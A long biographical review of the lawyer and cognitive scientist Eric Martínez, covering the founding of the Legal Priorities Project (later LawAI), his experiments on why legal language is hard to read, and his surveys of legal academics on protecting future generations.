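# Eric Martínez: Career and Research on Legal Language, Future Generations and AI

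## Training, academic posts and the Legal Priorities Project

Eric Martínez is a lawyer and cognitive scientist who studies how people and machines understand the law. He holds degrees from Harvard Law School and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and he co-founded the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation that later became the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Much of his research consists of experiments and surveys on questions such as why contracts are so hard to read and whether the law should protect people who will live more than a century from now. He also does some research of the kind legal scholars mostly do, which is to read cases and statutes and argue from them.

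Some of this work directly concerns AI. He has surveyed the public on what legal protection an AI system should have if it could feel pleasure and pain, a question on which lawmakers have little evidence. He also re-examined the bar exam score that OpenAI reported for its GPT-4 model, a score that had shaped lawyers' expectations of such models. His studies of contracts and statutes are also somewhat relevant to AI, since language models now read and draft such documents.

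### Degrees and posts

Martínez received his BA from Florida State University in 2015 and then taught English and the humanities for the Spanish Ministry of Education until 2016. According to the CV on the University of Chicago Law School's *Eric Martínez* page, he received his JD from Harvard in 2019. He then spent a year as a research associate in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences before starting a PhD in cognitive science, which he completed in 2024. He is a member of the Massachusetts bar, and his CV lists five programming languages.

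His doctoral supervisor was Edward Gibson, an MIT cognitive scientist who studies how people process sentences and why some sentence structures strain memory. Francis Mollica, a cognitive scientist who builds computational models of language, worked with them on the legal-language studies.

Martínez received several honours in 2022, midway through his doctorate and before he had a teaching post in law or psychology. The three men shared that year's Ig Nobel Prize in Literature, which the magazine *Annals of Improbable Research* gives for work that makes people laugh and then think. The Cognitive Science Society gave Martínez its prize for computational modelling in applied cognition, and the Society for Empirical Legal Studies made him runner-up for its Theodore Eisenberg Award. An Editor's Choice Award from the American Psychological Association followed in 2024.

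Martínez joined the University of Chicago Law School in 2024 as Earl B. Dickerson Fellow and Instructor in Law, and taught a seminar there in 2025 on law, mind and brain. The law school still listed him as a fellow in June 2026, and a Stanford Law School speaker biography, *Eric Martinez*, gives the same title. Law schools usually offer such fellowships for a fixed term to people seeking a permanent professorship, so the title may not stay current. An older LawAI staff page, *Eric Martínez*, is out of date and still lists him as a research fellow and PhD candidate.

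### Experimental jurisprudence

Much of his research is in experimental jurisprudence, which uses surveys and experiments to study questions of legal theory, such as what people take a legal concept to mean. Philosophers of law have long based arguments on intuitions they assume people share, and researchers in this field think that assumption should be tested.

The standard example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated in 1958. If the rule is meant to keep visitors safe and an ambulance needs to reach an injured person, the purpose seems to favour letting it in even though the text forbids it. Hart and Fuller could only rely on their own intuitions, and appeal to their readers', about whether the ambulance breaks the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) describes how Struchiner,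 Hannikainen and Almeida put cases of this type to lay people in 2020. Driving a car through the park at full speed goes against both the text and the purpose. Mounting a working truck on a pedestal as a monument goes against only the text, walking about swinging a chainsaw goes against only the purpose, and taking a quiet stroll goes against neither. Participants most often said the speeding driver broke the rule, followed by the truck case and then the chainsaw case, and seldom said the stroller did. This suggests that ordinary people give weight to both text and purpose, but more to text. Later experiments found that lawyers give the text even more weight than lay people do.

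Such a result does not settle what a court should do. Most experimentalists offer their data as a supplement to philosophical argument, and few want the opinions of people without legal training to displace what lawyers know from practice, which critics warn against. Some conclude that the law should reject the lay view. The legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, for example, studied how people understand consent and argued that the law should not simply adopt their concept of it. Martínez's surveys call for the same caution. If most people say that the law should protect some group more than it does, legislators learn something about public opinion but still need an argument that the public is right.

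Martínez and his regular co-author, Christoph Winter, wrote a chapter for the *Cambridge Handbook of Experimental Jurisprudence*. The handbook's editor, Kevin Tobia, is a law professor at Georgetown University and one of the field's main advocates.

### Longtermism and the founding of the project

Winter and Martínez came to work together through longtermism, the view that making the long-run future go well deserves particular concern. For example, a government might have to choose between spending money on hospital treatment today and spending it on preventing an engineered pandemic that has a small chance of killing everyone. An ordinary comparison weighs the patients against the people now alive whom the pandemic might kill. A longtermist also counts everyone who would otherwise have lived in later centuries, which can change the answer even when the chance of disaster is very small. Legal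 longtermism is the view that law and legal institutions ought to protect people who will live in the far future.

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project came from the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018, while Martínez was a student there. Members of the effective altruism movement try to use evidence and argument to work out where their time and money will do the most good. The group wanted to know what a legal scholar with that aim should work on.

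Accounts of the project's origin differ by up to two years because they count from different events. *Institute for Law and AI*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, dates the idea to 2018 and the organisation's founding to 2020. The preparatory work took place between the two. Winter recalls "early discussions in 2019" in his message in LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and the Legal Priorities Project dated its inception to late 2019 in its annual report for 2022. Jonas Schuett publicly launched the project with an announcement on the EA Forum on 30 August 2020. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the institute's current account of itself, describes Winter and Martínez meeting and launching the project at Harvard in 2019, which fits the other dates only if "launching" means starting work.

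The founding team was Martínez, Winter, Cullen O'Keefe and Schuett. Winter, who had written his doctorate on utilitarianism and criminal law, taught at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, and was a visiting scholar in psychology at Harvard. He is now an assistant professor of law and AI at Cambridge and directs LawAI. O'Keefe worked for several years at OpenAI and is now LawAI's director of research. Schuett later moved to the Centre for the Governance of AI. ProPublica's page of tax filings for the project's nonprofit corporation, *Legal Priorities Inc*, lists Martínez as treasurer from 2020, with Winter as president, Schuett as secretary, and O'Keefe and Bradly Condon as directors.

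The project's first funder was Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who gave two rounds of funding on the advice of Effective Giving, an organisation that advises large donors. In 2020 the corporation took in $156,499, spent about $50,000 and paid its officers nothing. By the launch, the founders had already held a seminar at Harvard Law School and run a first summer research fellowship.

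### The research agenda

The founders called their field "legal priorities research". In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), Winter described it as an attempt to use law to solve the largest problems in the world, as opposed to the largest problems within law. He granted that a scholar could set priorities without being a longtermist. He asked legal scholars to be explicit about how they choose their questions and what they assume when choosing them.

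Winter also gave an example of how existing law might already apply to a longtermist concern. Some legal systems punish a person who sets fire to a house even if nobody was inside, because the arsonist risked endangering someone. Winter suggested that a company might meet the same test if it develops a very powerful AI system without making sure that it will not go badly wrong, even if nobody can yet say who is in danger or how. He offered this as a possibility for lawyers to look into, and it would take a lot of argument to persuade a court.

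In January 2021, Winter, Schuett and colleagues published *Legal Priorities Research: A Research Agenda*, with Martínez third among its ten authors. It opens by arguing that choosing between research topics is important and that legal scholars neglect this choice. It then suggests projects in four focus areas, which are artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, institutional design and meta-research (research about research). It ends with two candidates for later work, space governance and animal law. The founders' list of main areas four months earlier had also included AI, but had extreme climate change in place of meta-research. A chapter on climate was again in preparation in 2022.

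Martínez was a research fellow at the project from 2020 to 2024, alongside his doctorate, and did most of his work there with Winter. The annual report for 2022 lists five academic papers by the pair. They are mainly about how lawyers and lay people view the legal protection of future generations; one is about what ordinary people mean by "existential risk", roughly a risk to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. The two were also planning an experiment with real judges and the researcher Piotr Bystranowski. Every judge would decide the same cases about catastrophic risks, such as pandemics or AI, but different groups would apply different laws. The researchers could then compare how much the different laws reduced the risk, and how willing judges were to intervene against a government.

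### From future generations to AI

The Legal Priorities Project began to shift towards AI in 2022 and made it the focus of its plans for 2023. Its annual report, published in May 2023, explains why. Forecasters now expected AI to transform society much sooner. Because of ChatGPT and GPT-4, lawyers and officials were taking AI seriously, though the project worried that some would now act on it without attending to the danger of systems that pursue the wrong goals. Researchers were also starting to agree on measures that would probably help, such as safety evaluations and controls on computing power, and lawyers could contribute to those.

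Two further reasons had little to do with AI. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a leading donor to effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022, and academics and policymakers became wary of anything labelled longtermist. The project also believed it had largely made the general case for future generations, so more papers on the subject would add less.

Money may also have played a part, though the report does not list it as a reason. By July 2022 the project had received nearly $1.2 million from the Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic arm, according to the EA Forum, several times the amount from the next largest source listed there. Its revenue fell from $1.46 million in 2022 to $0.96 million in 2023, according to filings collected by ProPublica. LawAI now gives a simpler explanation. It says the team explored several fields, became convinced that AI was the most important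 legal challenge of the time, and saw that few people were doing rigorous legal research on it. This is consistent with the 2023 report but omits the less comfortable half of the report's explanation.

As part of this change, the project said it would do less "field-building inspired research", such as surveys of law professors, which Martínez and Winter had conducted. It also planned no major new projects on general legal protection for future generations. But its plans still included his methods. The Legal Priorities Project proposed experiments on how judges and policymakers would interpret the key terms of a law, so that legislators could choose their wording before a crisis tested it. It also kept the planned experiment with judges.

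The project changed its name between May 2023, when it published that report under the old one, and July 2024, when O'Keefe's essay *Chips for Peace* appeared under the LawAI name, as the EA Forum records. The corporation kept filing its taxes as Legal Priorities Inc. It also grew quickly. Revenue reached $7.85 million in 2024, and LawAI reports that its staff rose from 20 to 28 during 2025 and that applications for its research fellowships rose from 638 to 6,089 in a year. Its teams now work on American law, European law and longer-range ideas such as "law-following AI", the proposal that developers build AI systems to refuse illegal actions.

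Martínez's fellowship ended in 2024, the year he moved to Chicago, but his University of Chicago Law School CV lists him as a founding board member of the organisation from 2020 to the present. The organisation's tax filings list him as treasurer in every year through 2024.

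## Why legal language is hard to read

Martínez's doctoral research asked why people find legal documents so hard to understand. One possible explanation is that readers haven't learned the specialist concepts, as with a chemistry paper. Another is that most of the concepts are familiar, such as owing money or causing damage, but lawyers write about them in a way that is hard to follow. If the writing is the problem, rewriting the documents would be enough, whereas readers who lack the concepts would need training or a lawyer.

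In his thesis, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity* (2024), Martínez attributes the difficulty of legal language mostly to how it is written. The thesis combines four lines of research he did with Gibson and Mollica, on contracts, federal statutes, how lawyers read legal texts, and how people write when they have to draft a law.

### Center-embedding

Legalese has several features that might slow a reader down, including rare words, passive verbs, blocks of capitals and long sentences. The feature that matters most in these studies is center-embedding, which means placing one clause inside another, so that the reader must hold the start of the outer clause in memory until it resumes. Mollica (2024), in *Is legal jargon actually a 'magic spell'?*, gives a short example: "the cat that chased the mouse avoided the dog". Few readers will have trouble with that. A lease might contain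 something harder, such as this invented sentence:

> The tenant, if the landlord, after inspecting the flat, finds damage that the tenant or a guest caused, shall pay for the repair within 30 days.

The reader meets "the tenant" and has to wait sixteen words for the verb that goes with it, "shall pay". Early in that wait the reader also meets "the landlord", which needs a verb of its own, "finds". For a few words both subjects are waiting at once, and working memory, the small store in which people keep what they are currently thinking about, has to hold them both. A plain version has the same content and nearly the same words:

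> If the landlord inspects the flat and finds damage that the tenant or a guest caused, the tenant must pay for the repair within 30 days.

Now each subject is next to its verb. A sentence gets harder to read as the distance between words that depend on each other grows, and that distance can be much greater in real statutes than in a lease. Mollica quotes a Massachusetts drunk-driving law in which "shall be punished" comes 111 words after the opening "Whoever".

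### Contracts

The first major paper was *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (2022). Martínez, Mollica and Gibson assembled about 10 million words of text, including about 3.5 million from contracts, and compared the contracts with nine other kinds of English, such as newspaper articles, film scripts and academic papers. The contracts had far more center-embedding, rare words, passives and unusual capitalization than the other texts. They also had more words that could be replaced with more common ones than any other genre.

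The researchers also ran two experiments with 184 people to test whether the features they had counted make contracts harder to understand. Participants read contract excerpts either in legalese or in a rewritten form with the same meaning, then answered questions about them and recalled what they could. The rewriting helped even though the concepts stayed the same, so the concepts were not the whole problem. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Martínez's former department, lay readers typically recalled about 38 percent of a legalese text and between 45 and 50 percent of a plain one.

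The researchers also varied the features separately. An MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences news story reports that removing center-embedding helped readers most. Replacing rare words such as "lessor" and "lessee" with "landlord" and "tenant" also helped. Changing the passives and the capitals made no difference.

*What did I sign?*, an earlier conference paper from the same project, found that people with more experience of written language understood contracts better but did not remember more. Legalese hurt their performance about as much as everyone else's.

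These results show that the writing causes part of the difficulty. The concepts may cause some of it too, although the paper's title implies that they do not. Readers of the plain versions still recalled only half of what they had read. Some of that loss must be ordinary forgetting, but the experiments cannot show how much comes from unfamiliar ideas.

Ken Adams, who wrote a leading style manual for contract drafting, had a different objection. In *A Comparative Corpus Analysis Tells Us Nothing We Don't Already Know*, a 2022 post on his site Adams Drafting, he argued that drafters already know what bad contracts look like and need help with particular usages, which word counts cannot give. He expected even a clear contract to score worse than a magazine article, since contracts have a narrower and more complicated job. He also disliked the paper's model rewrite, which moves a definition out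 of the middle of a sentence but leaves the rest, in his view, "still a mess". Adams is right that the corpus gives only a crude measure, and a drafter would learn more from his manual. But his post hardly discusses the experiments, which are the part that separates harmful features from harmless ones.

A more recent study, led by Olivia Bullock, found that jurors who struggled with legal jargon voted guilty more often and were less confident in the judicial system afterward, according to the University of Florida's *Legal jargon increases guilty verdicts, reduces trust in judicial system* (March 2026). The study suggests that hard legal language can affect what people decide as well as what they remember, though it did not repeat the contract experiments.

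### Lawyers as readers

Lawyers are a better test of the two answers because they already know the legal concepts. In 2023 Martínez, Mollica and Gibson reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that they had given the same reading tasks to 105 American attorneys. Despite their training, the attorneys recalled less of the legalese (about 45 percent) than of the plain versions (more than 50 percent). Lay readers remembered about as much of the plain text as lawyers did of the legalese, although lawyers probably differ from the average participant in more than their training.

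The paper's larger aim was to find out why lawyers write this way. Gibson had expected the explanation to be the "curse of knowledge", meaning that lawyers read legalese so easily that they do not notice how hard it is for others. The researchers rejected this once they saw that lawyers struggled too. They then had a second group of more than 100 lawyers rate the excerpts, to test four other explanations:

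- Lawyers copy old documents because it is convenient.
- They want to sound like lawyers to their colleagues.
- They want to protect their fees by keeping clients dependent.
- The information is so complex that only legalese can convey it precisely.

The lawyers rated the plain versions higher in quality, thought clients more likely to sign them, and were more willing to hire their writers. They considered the two versions equally enforceable. If legalese impressed colleagues or gave better legal protection, the lawyers should have rated the legalese versions higher. The researchers concluded that copying was the only explanation left.

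Adams makes a much stronger criticism of this paper in *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* (2023). He thought the "legalese" excerpt in a sample pair was a caricature. It contained the terms *inter se*, *scienter* and "hereinbefore", which he found in 21, 13 and 201 of the contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days. "Hereunder" appeared in more than 9,000. He thought the "simple" excerpt was closer to normal legalese. If he is right, the lawyers were rejecting something that few of them would ever write, and their ratings are weak evidence of what they think of the style they use every day.

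Adams also pointed out that the curse of knowledge makes people misjudge their audience. A lawyer may find legalese tiring and still overestimate what a client can follow, so the recall results do not rule out this explanation. That seems right, but his complaint about the enforceability question is weaker. He argued that two texts with the same meaning must be equally enforceable, so asking lawyers about it was like asking whether the earth is round. But defenders of legalese often say that it is safer, so it is useful to learn that most lawyers, when asked, do not think so.

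Adams sent Martínez a draft of the post. Martínez replied that a lot of it looked "pretty reasonable" and that he had some comments, but he and his co-authors eventually decided not to offer any.

Martínez did answer another critic, Jeremy Telman, a law professor at Oklahoma City University. Telman told Scientific American that lawyers keep odd wording because courts have already interpreted it, and new wording is risky. Martínez responded that bulletproof wording might never have ended up in court. That is a fair point about the original wording, but Telman's argument is that once a court has ruled on a phrase, even a bad one, its meaning is known. There is also little money in fixing old forms. *Readable Contracts, part 2*, from the University of Texas, notes that templates save time and that, by one estimate, fewer than 0.1 percent of contracts end in litigation.

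Some scholars doubt that plainer consumer contracts would change much. Telman accepts online terms without reading them because there are too many and they are too long. Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at Chicago, once printed his iTunes contract, which was more than two storeys long, and hung it in the law library. He thinks simplifying such documents would not protect consumers from a powerful company.

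### Federal statutes

Governments have more control over the style of statutes than of private contracts, and American presidents have been asking for plainer official language since Richard Nixon in 1972. In *So much for plain language*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson checked whether the laws had changed by comparing every law Congress had passed since 1951 with fiction, non-fiction, magazines and newspapers from about the same years. The texts totaled roughly 225 million words. Throughout the period, the laws had more center-embedding, rare words, passives and capitals than the other texts, and most of these features had not meaningfully declined. An earlier conference version, which stopped at 2009, found that some had become more common.

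The measurements are rough. To count center-embedding, the researchers had software find each dependent clause and check whether another word followed it in the sentence. By that rule, a sentence that opens with an "if" clause seems to count as center-embedded, even when it is easy to read, like the plain version of the lease above. Statutes are full of conditions, so this may exaggerate the gap. The researchers also dropped all sentences of fewer than ten words to get rid of headings, which removed about a third of the sentences from both sets of texts. This probably narrows the gap, because in ordinary prose many of those would have been real, simple sentences.

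The researchers concluded that top-down efforts to simplify legal language had largely failed. This goes a little too far, because the efforts were mostly not aimed at statutes. Nixon's instruction concerned the rules and notices in the *Federal Register*, and Jimmy Carter's 1978 order concerned regulations. The Center for Plain Language's *Brief History of the U.S. Federal Plain Language Movement* describes years of training and guidelines for government agencies, which do not write statutes. The study used a corpus of laws, so it cannot show whether agency documents have improved. It does show that Congress did not adopt plain language on its own.

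### Spells and edits

Copying can explain why convoluted sentences persist, but not how they were first written. In 2023 Gibson guessed that the complexity builds up through revision. He suggested that a drafter starts with a simple rule, thinks of another condition, and finds it easier to add it to the existing sentence than to start a new one. The researchers named this the copy-and-edit hypothesis.

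Their alternative was the "magic spell" hypothesis, that center-embedding in laws, like rhyme in spells, might signal that the words have authority. Laws and spells are both supposed to change the world. A law, for example, makes an act a crime by declaring it one. Philosophers call such language performative, and people often mark it with an unusual style. In a pilot experiment, participants rhymed in 58.8 percent of sentences when they wrote a spell but in 1.8 percent when they wrote about an event involving one.

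In *Even laypeople use legalese* (2024), also published in PNAS, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson tested the two ideas by having 286 people without legal training write texts. The paper begins with an analysis of a 59-million-word corpus, in which federal laws had several times as many center-embedded clauses as any of six other genres. The researchers counted these clauses more directly than in the earlier statutes study, so the basic finding does not depend on that study's rough rule.

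The fullest account of the experiments is in a conference version of the paper, which has slightly fewer participants. In the first experiment, 200 people each wrote eight short texts about crimes such as arson, bribery and drunk driving. They wrote half of the texts in the role of a lawmaker drafting a law against the crime, and half in the role of a fiction writer telling a story about someone who commits it. The researchers sometimes gave them every detail at the start, and sometimes gave them more details to work in after they had finished a draft.

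If revision causes the complexity, people should center-embed more when they edit a draft than when they write from scratch. If the style signals authority, they should center-embed more in laws than in stories, even when they write the law in one go. The second prediction held. About 48 percent of the sentences in the laws had center-embedding, compared with 6 percent in the stories, and editing made no significant difference to either.

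Stories differ from laws in many ways, so a second experiment with 80 people used a closer comparison. Participants wrote either a law or, in the role of a tour guide warning foreign visitors, an explanation of a law, with the same facts in both tasks. Center-embedding appeared in about 55 percent of the sentences in the laws and 26 percent in the explanations. The gap was still large but considerably smaller than in the first experiment, which suggests that some of the original difference came from the simplicity of stories. MIT News incorrectly reported that people did not use center-embedding in the explanations.

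Adams objected again in *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*. He argued that prose that regulates conduct is more constrained than prose that tells or explains, so it may come out differently whatever the writer intends. The tour-guide experiment reduces this worry without removing it. He also argued that people know from lifelong exposure that legal prose is bloated, so they may simply have copied its style, with no thought of authority. Gibson described the result in similar terms, telling MIT News that people seem to know an implicit rule about "how laws should sound" and follow it. This second objection is harder to answer because imitating a genre and signalling authority would produce the same sentences, and the experiments measured only the sentences.

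Telling the two apart requires asking readers whether complex laws seem more authoritative. A later study, *The socio-pragmatic function of linguistic complexity in the domain of law*, had people rate legal provisions that varied in syntax, jargon and the use of "shall". Provisions with more jargon seemed more authoritative when the syntax was simple and "shall" was absent. So jargon may well work as a signal when nothing else marks the text as law. This gives some support to the general idea, though Martínez and his colleagues had measured their writers' use of center-embedding, not jargon.

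The evidence against copy-and-edit is also limited. Each participant revised a text once, within minutes of writing it. Real statutes and contracts have many drafters over the years, and the later ones often do not feel free to rewrite what they inherit. The experiment also did not test plain copying, which the 2023 paper had not ruled out and which Adams regards as the main reason legalese persists. The safest conclusion is that editing is not necessary to produce convoluted laws, since ordinary people produce them at the first attempt.

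Mollica finds hope in the magic spell idea, because if center-embedding only serves to mark a text as law, drafters could choose another marker that does not make the text harder to read. Gibson's group has also planned to look for center-embedding in older British laws and in the Code of Hammurabi, from about 1750 BC. Gibson suspects that center-embedding was an accident of how people wrote the first laws.

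### Ordinary meaning and fair notice

American courts hold that the law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court wrote that the warning should be "in language that the common world will understand". Judges also presume that the words of a statute have their ordinary meaning, and textualists hold that judges should decide cases by that meaning and give little weight to what legislators intended. Martínez argues in the thesis that his findings call into question the "coherence and legitimacy" of all three ideas, so far as they rest on the notion that lay people can understand the law.

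The argument is strong when applied to fair notice. Jesse Cross, a legal scholar, reached a similar view in *The Fair Notice Fiction* (2024), which disputes the Supreme Court's claim that reading statutes by their original public meaning makes them readable for ordinary people. Martínez and his co-authors read Cross as accepting that law has to be complex and wanting to relax the demand that everyone be able to understand it. They would instead keep the demand and have legislators write more plainly. Their experiments partly support this, but the reading tests used excerpts from contracts, and the evidence on statutes consists of counts of linguistic features and short criminal laws written by lay people. None of the studies tested whether a complex statute, such as a tax code, would still work if it were rewritten plainly.

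People can also have notice of a law without being able to read it. Most drivers know the alcohol limit, but very few have read the 111 words in the Massachusetts statute. *Textualism as Fair Notice?*, an article in the *Washington Law Review*, argues that the need for some effort does not by itself make notice unfair, because there is no agreed standard for how much time, money or skill people should have to spend on learning their obligations.

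The argument has less force against ordinary meaning, because judges who ask whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" are asking what a word means. Center-embedding makes a sentence hard to hold in memory, but every word in it may still have its everyday sense. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* challenges ordinary meaning more directly, reporting studies in which lay people took legal texts to communicate technical meanings. If so, a judge who gives a legal term its everyday sense may be departing from what the public expects.

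This does not refute textualism as a whole, because its supporters also defend it on other grounds, such as the rule of law. A textualist could concede that few citizens can read a statute and still think judges should stick to what the legislature enacted. But textualists can no longer easily argue that their method is fair because ordinary people can look up the law and see what it requires.

Martínez has since turned to how judges use the textualist's tools. His article *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025) takes up the old question of whether judges cite dictionaries and linguistic canons, which are rules of thumb for reading statutes, in a sincere attempt to find the ordinary meaning or to justify a result they already prefer. The question has become more pressing since the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts generally accepted a government agency's reasonable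 reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now have to resolve the ambiguity themselves.

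## Whether the law should protect future generations

While Martínez was studying how well people understand the law, he also began to ask what they think it should do. He surveyed legal academics twice around 2021, once with Kevin Tobia on long-running disputes in legal theory and once with Christoph Winter on how far the law should protect people who do not exist yet.

### What law professors believe

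Legal scholars often make conflicting claims about whether a theory has won or died. At her Senate confirmation hearing in 2010, Elena Kagan said that "we are all originalists", meaning people who think judges should give the US Constitution the meaning it had at its adoption. Three years later, the law professor Garrett Epps published *Originalism Is Dead*. In *What Do Law Professors Believe About Law and the Legal Academy?*, Martínez and Tobia (2023) counted how many law professors accept such theories.

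In the summer of 2021, Martínez and Tobia emailed 3,246 professors at fifty highly ranked American law schools, and 555 of them, about 17 percent, took part. Another 112 took part through a public link. In one part of the survey, 512 professors answered at least some of twenty-five questions on legal theory. Martínez and Tobia asked them to judge each view separately, whereas an earlier survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers had asked people to choose between rival views. Professors could accept, lean towards, lean against or reject each view, or give another answer such as "it depends". They could therefore accept two theories that scholars usually present as rivals.

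If we count respondents who leaned towards a view along with those who accepted it, 77 percent endorsed purposivism, the view that judges should read a statute in light of its purpose, and 61 percent endorsed textualism. At least a third must therefore have endorsed both. Only 17 percent endorsed originalism, and 76 percent opposed it.

Martínez and Tobia also asked which groups include at least some "persons" whose interests domestic law should protect. Nearly everyone accepted people inside the country, and 54 percent accepted people who will be born in the next 50 years. People who will exist only in the very distant future were accepted by 34.5 percent, fewer than the 40 percent who accepted corporations, which American law already treats as persons for many purposes.

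Martínez and Tobia calculate that 369 respondents would be enough to estimate the views of the country's roughly 9,500 full-time law professors to within five percentage points. But the formula assumes a random sample, and five in six of the professors they emailed did not take part. Those who did may have unusual views. About three quarters called themselves at least somewhat liberal, and there is little public data on law professors as a whole to compare them with. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the main result on originalism still holds, because originalists could be a majority only if they made up more than half of the professors who did not take part.

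### How much protection academics want

Martínez and Winter surveyed 516 legal academics, mostly at leading universities in English-speaking countries. Almost nine in ten were professors and four in five were at least somewhat liberal, according to Riley Harris's summary of their paper.

Martínez and Winter (2022) report in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* that participants rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups, and how much it should. "Welfare" covered people's rights, interests and well-being. The groups included living people, animals, the environment and future people. Winter told Hear This Idea that the survey split future people into those living within the next 25 years, 25 to 100 years from now, and more than 100 years from now.

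On average, the academics thought the law should protect people living more than 100 years from now about three times as much as it does. That would give those future people roughly the protection the academics thought living people already have. The gap between actual and desired protection was wider for them than for any other group in the survey.

Harris notes that the academics also wanted more protection for the present generation, and still wanted it to have more than future generations, so they did not necessarily think that people in the far future should count equally with people today. Winter similarly said in his interview that the answers do not imply a discount rate of zero. A discount rate is the percentage by which a cost or benefit loses value for each year it lies in the future. American regulators use one when they compare the costs and benefits of a rule. At 3 percent a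 year, a million dollars' worth of harm a century from now counts as about $52,000 today. An academic could find that figure much too low and still think that later harms should count for somewhat less.

The academics' wish for more protection may be consistent with the survey of American professors, most of whom denied that people in the very distant future are legal persons. The law can protect something without treating it as a person, as it does with historic buildings. The two surveys also used different time spans and sampled different countries.

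### Standing for people who do not exist yet

One way to protect future people would be to let someone sue on their behalf. Martínez and Winter asked respondents whether existing law offers a reasonable basis for giving various groups standing, the right to bring a claim before a court. According to a review of the paper that the Environmental Law Institute republished, 68 percent of respondents said yes for people living up to 100 years from now and 51 percent for people living after that. The figures were 74 percent for the environment and 59 percent for non-human animals.

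These figures are high for something courts have almost never allowed. Harris writes that future generations have never been able to sue, whereas the Environmental Law Institute's review lists a few cases in which courts arguably let them, including *Minors Oposa* in the Philippines and a 2016 case in Pakistan. The disagreement is partly about how to describe such cases. The plaintiffs in *Minors Oposa* were living children, who sued over logging on behalf of themselves and future generations. In the United States, a person who sues generally has to show an injury that has happened or is about to happen, which people who have not yet been born cannot do.

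The question also set a fairly low standard, because lawyers often think an argument has a reasonable basis and still expect it to lose. The result suggests that about half of these academics would not dismiss such a claim as baseless, but it does not show that they would rule for it.

In *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"*, the constitutional scholar Pinto e Netto (2026) argues that future generations cannot hold rights in the present because the category is too vague and unstable. A court has to know who holds a right and what it covers before it can decide whether anyone has violated it. This is a serious objection to giving future generations standing, but a weaker one to protecting them by law in general. A legislature could ban dangerous experiments on viruses, partly for the sake of people in the next century, without giving those people any rights.

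### Whether law can reach that far

Martínez and Winter asked the academics whether there are feasible, predictable legal ways to influence the distant future, since legal protection would do little without them. Of the academics, 74.5 percent agreed at least somewhat that such ways exist for influencing the world at least 100 years from now, and 40.9 percent agreed at least somewhat for 1,000 years or more.

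The academics also judged separate areas of law. The Environmental Law Institute's review gives the share who agreed that each area contains such mechanisms:

| Area of law | 100+ years | 1,000+ years |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 86% | 55% |
| Constitutional | 82% | 43% |
| Property | 78% | 44% |
| International | 77% | 47% |
| Tort (civil liability) | 73% | 33% |
| Administrative | 72% | 37% |
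| Contract | 64% | 33% |
| Criminal | 63% | 32% |

The longer-range answers are doubtful. More academics thought that environmental law could influence the world 1,000 years from now than thought that law in general could, although environmental law is part of law. Harris suggests that people underestimate what law can do when the question is abstract. It is at least as likely that many of them had no settled view and found it easier to agree when asked about a concrete field. It is also difficult to think of a predictable way for contract law to shape the world 1,000 years from now, yet a third agreed that it offers such ways.

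The academics were less confident about AI than about any other risk or cause in the survey. Only 56 percent thought the law could predictably influence the long-term future with regard to AI, compared with 65 percent for synthetic biology, 66 percent for nuclear war and 84 percent for climate change. One possible reason is that in 2021 there were decades of environmental treaties and statutes but very little law on AI. If so, the figure may reflect what was familiar to the academics more than what the law could achieve. The Legal Priorities Project nonetheless later made AI its focus.

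History gives some support to both sides. Harris points out that Roman law still influences many legal systems, but also that national constitutions have lasted only about 17 years on average. The Roman example is weaker than it looks because the survey question was about predictable influence, and Roman jurists could hardly have planned their enormous effect on modern Europe.

Martínez and Winter concede that legal scholars may be poor judges of long-run effects. They mention the availability bias, which leads people to give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, and the conjunction fallacy, which leads people to rate a detailed story as more likely than one part of it. For example, "a court enforces a climate law and emissions fall" may sound more likely than "emissions fall", though it cannot be. They suggest surveying forecasters, who have more practice at prediction. That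 would help with the next few decades, but no forecaster has a track record over 100 years.

### Experimental longtermist jurisprudence

Martínez and Winter named this kind of research "experimental longtermist jurisprudence" in a chapter with that title in *Advances in Experimental Philosophy of Law*, which The Experimental Philosophy Blog dates to 2024. The chapter starts from what they see as a mismatch between how much future generations matter and how little the law does for them. Future people have no representatives in the legislature, they cannot sue, and governments give them little weight when they compare costs and benefits.

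The programme aims to find out where the mismatch comes from, whether it is justified, and what lawmakers could do about it if it is not. The surveys bear mainly on whether it is justified. Studies of bias would help explain where it comes from. If legislators neglect pandemics because none has killed many people recently, that would explain the neglect without justifying it. The experiment that Martínez and Winter planned with judges concerns what lawmakers could do.

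The second aim is the most ambitious, because surveys alone cannot achieve it. Martínez and Winter next argued that support for more protection is so widespread that longtermists should change what they spend their time on.

### The "common sense" argument

Legal longtermists had tended to assume that most people do not share their principles, so that their main job was to persuade them. In a post on the German-based site Verfassungsblog in August 2022, Martínez and Winter argued that this is a mistake. Their case has three premises:

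1. Legal experts and lay people both think the law should protect the far future much more than it does.
2. Legal experts think the law can do so in feasible and predictable ways.
3. These views hold across the main demographic groups.

They concluded that legal longtermism is common sense, and that its supporters should put less effort into defending the principle and more into turning it into policy. They called it a "democratic mandate".

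For the first premise they relied on the academics and on a separate survey of over 1,000 American adults, who gave broadly similar answers. But neither group had to make trade-offs. Participants could raise the score for future people without lowering anyone else's, and the academics did want more protection for several groups at once. No government can spend more on everyone. Someone who gives future people 70 points might still oppose a fuel tax that would help them.

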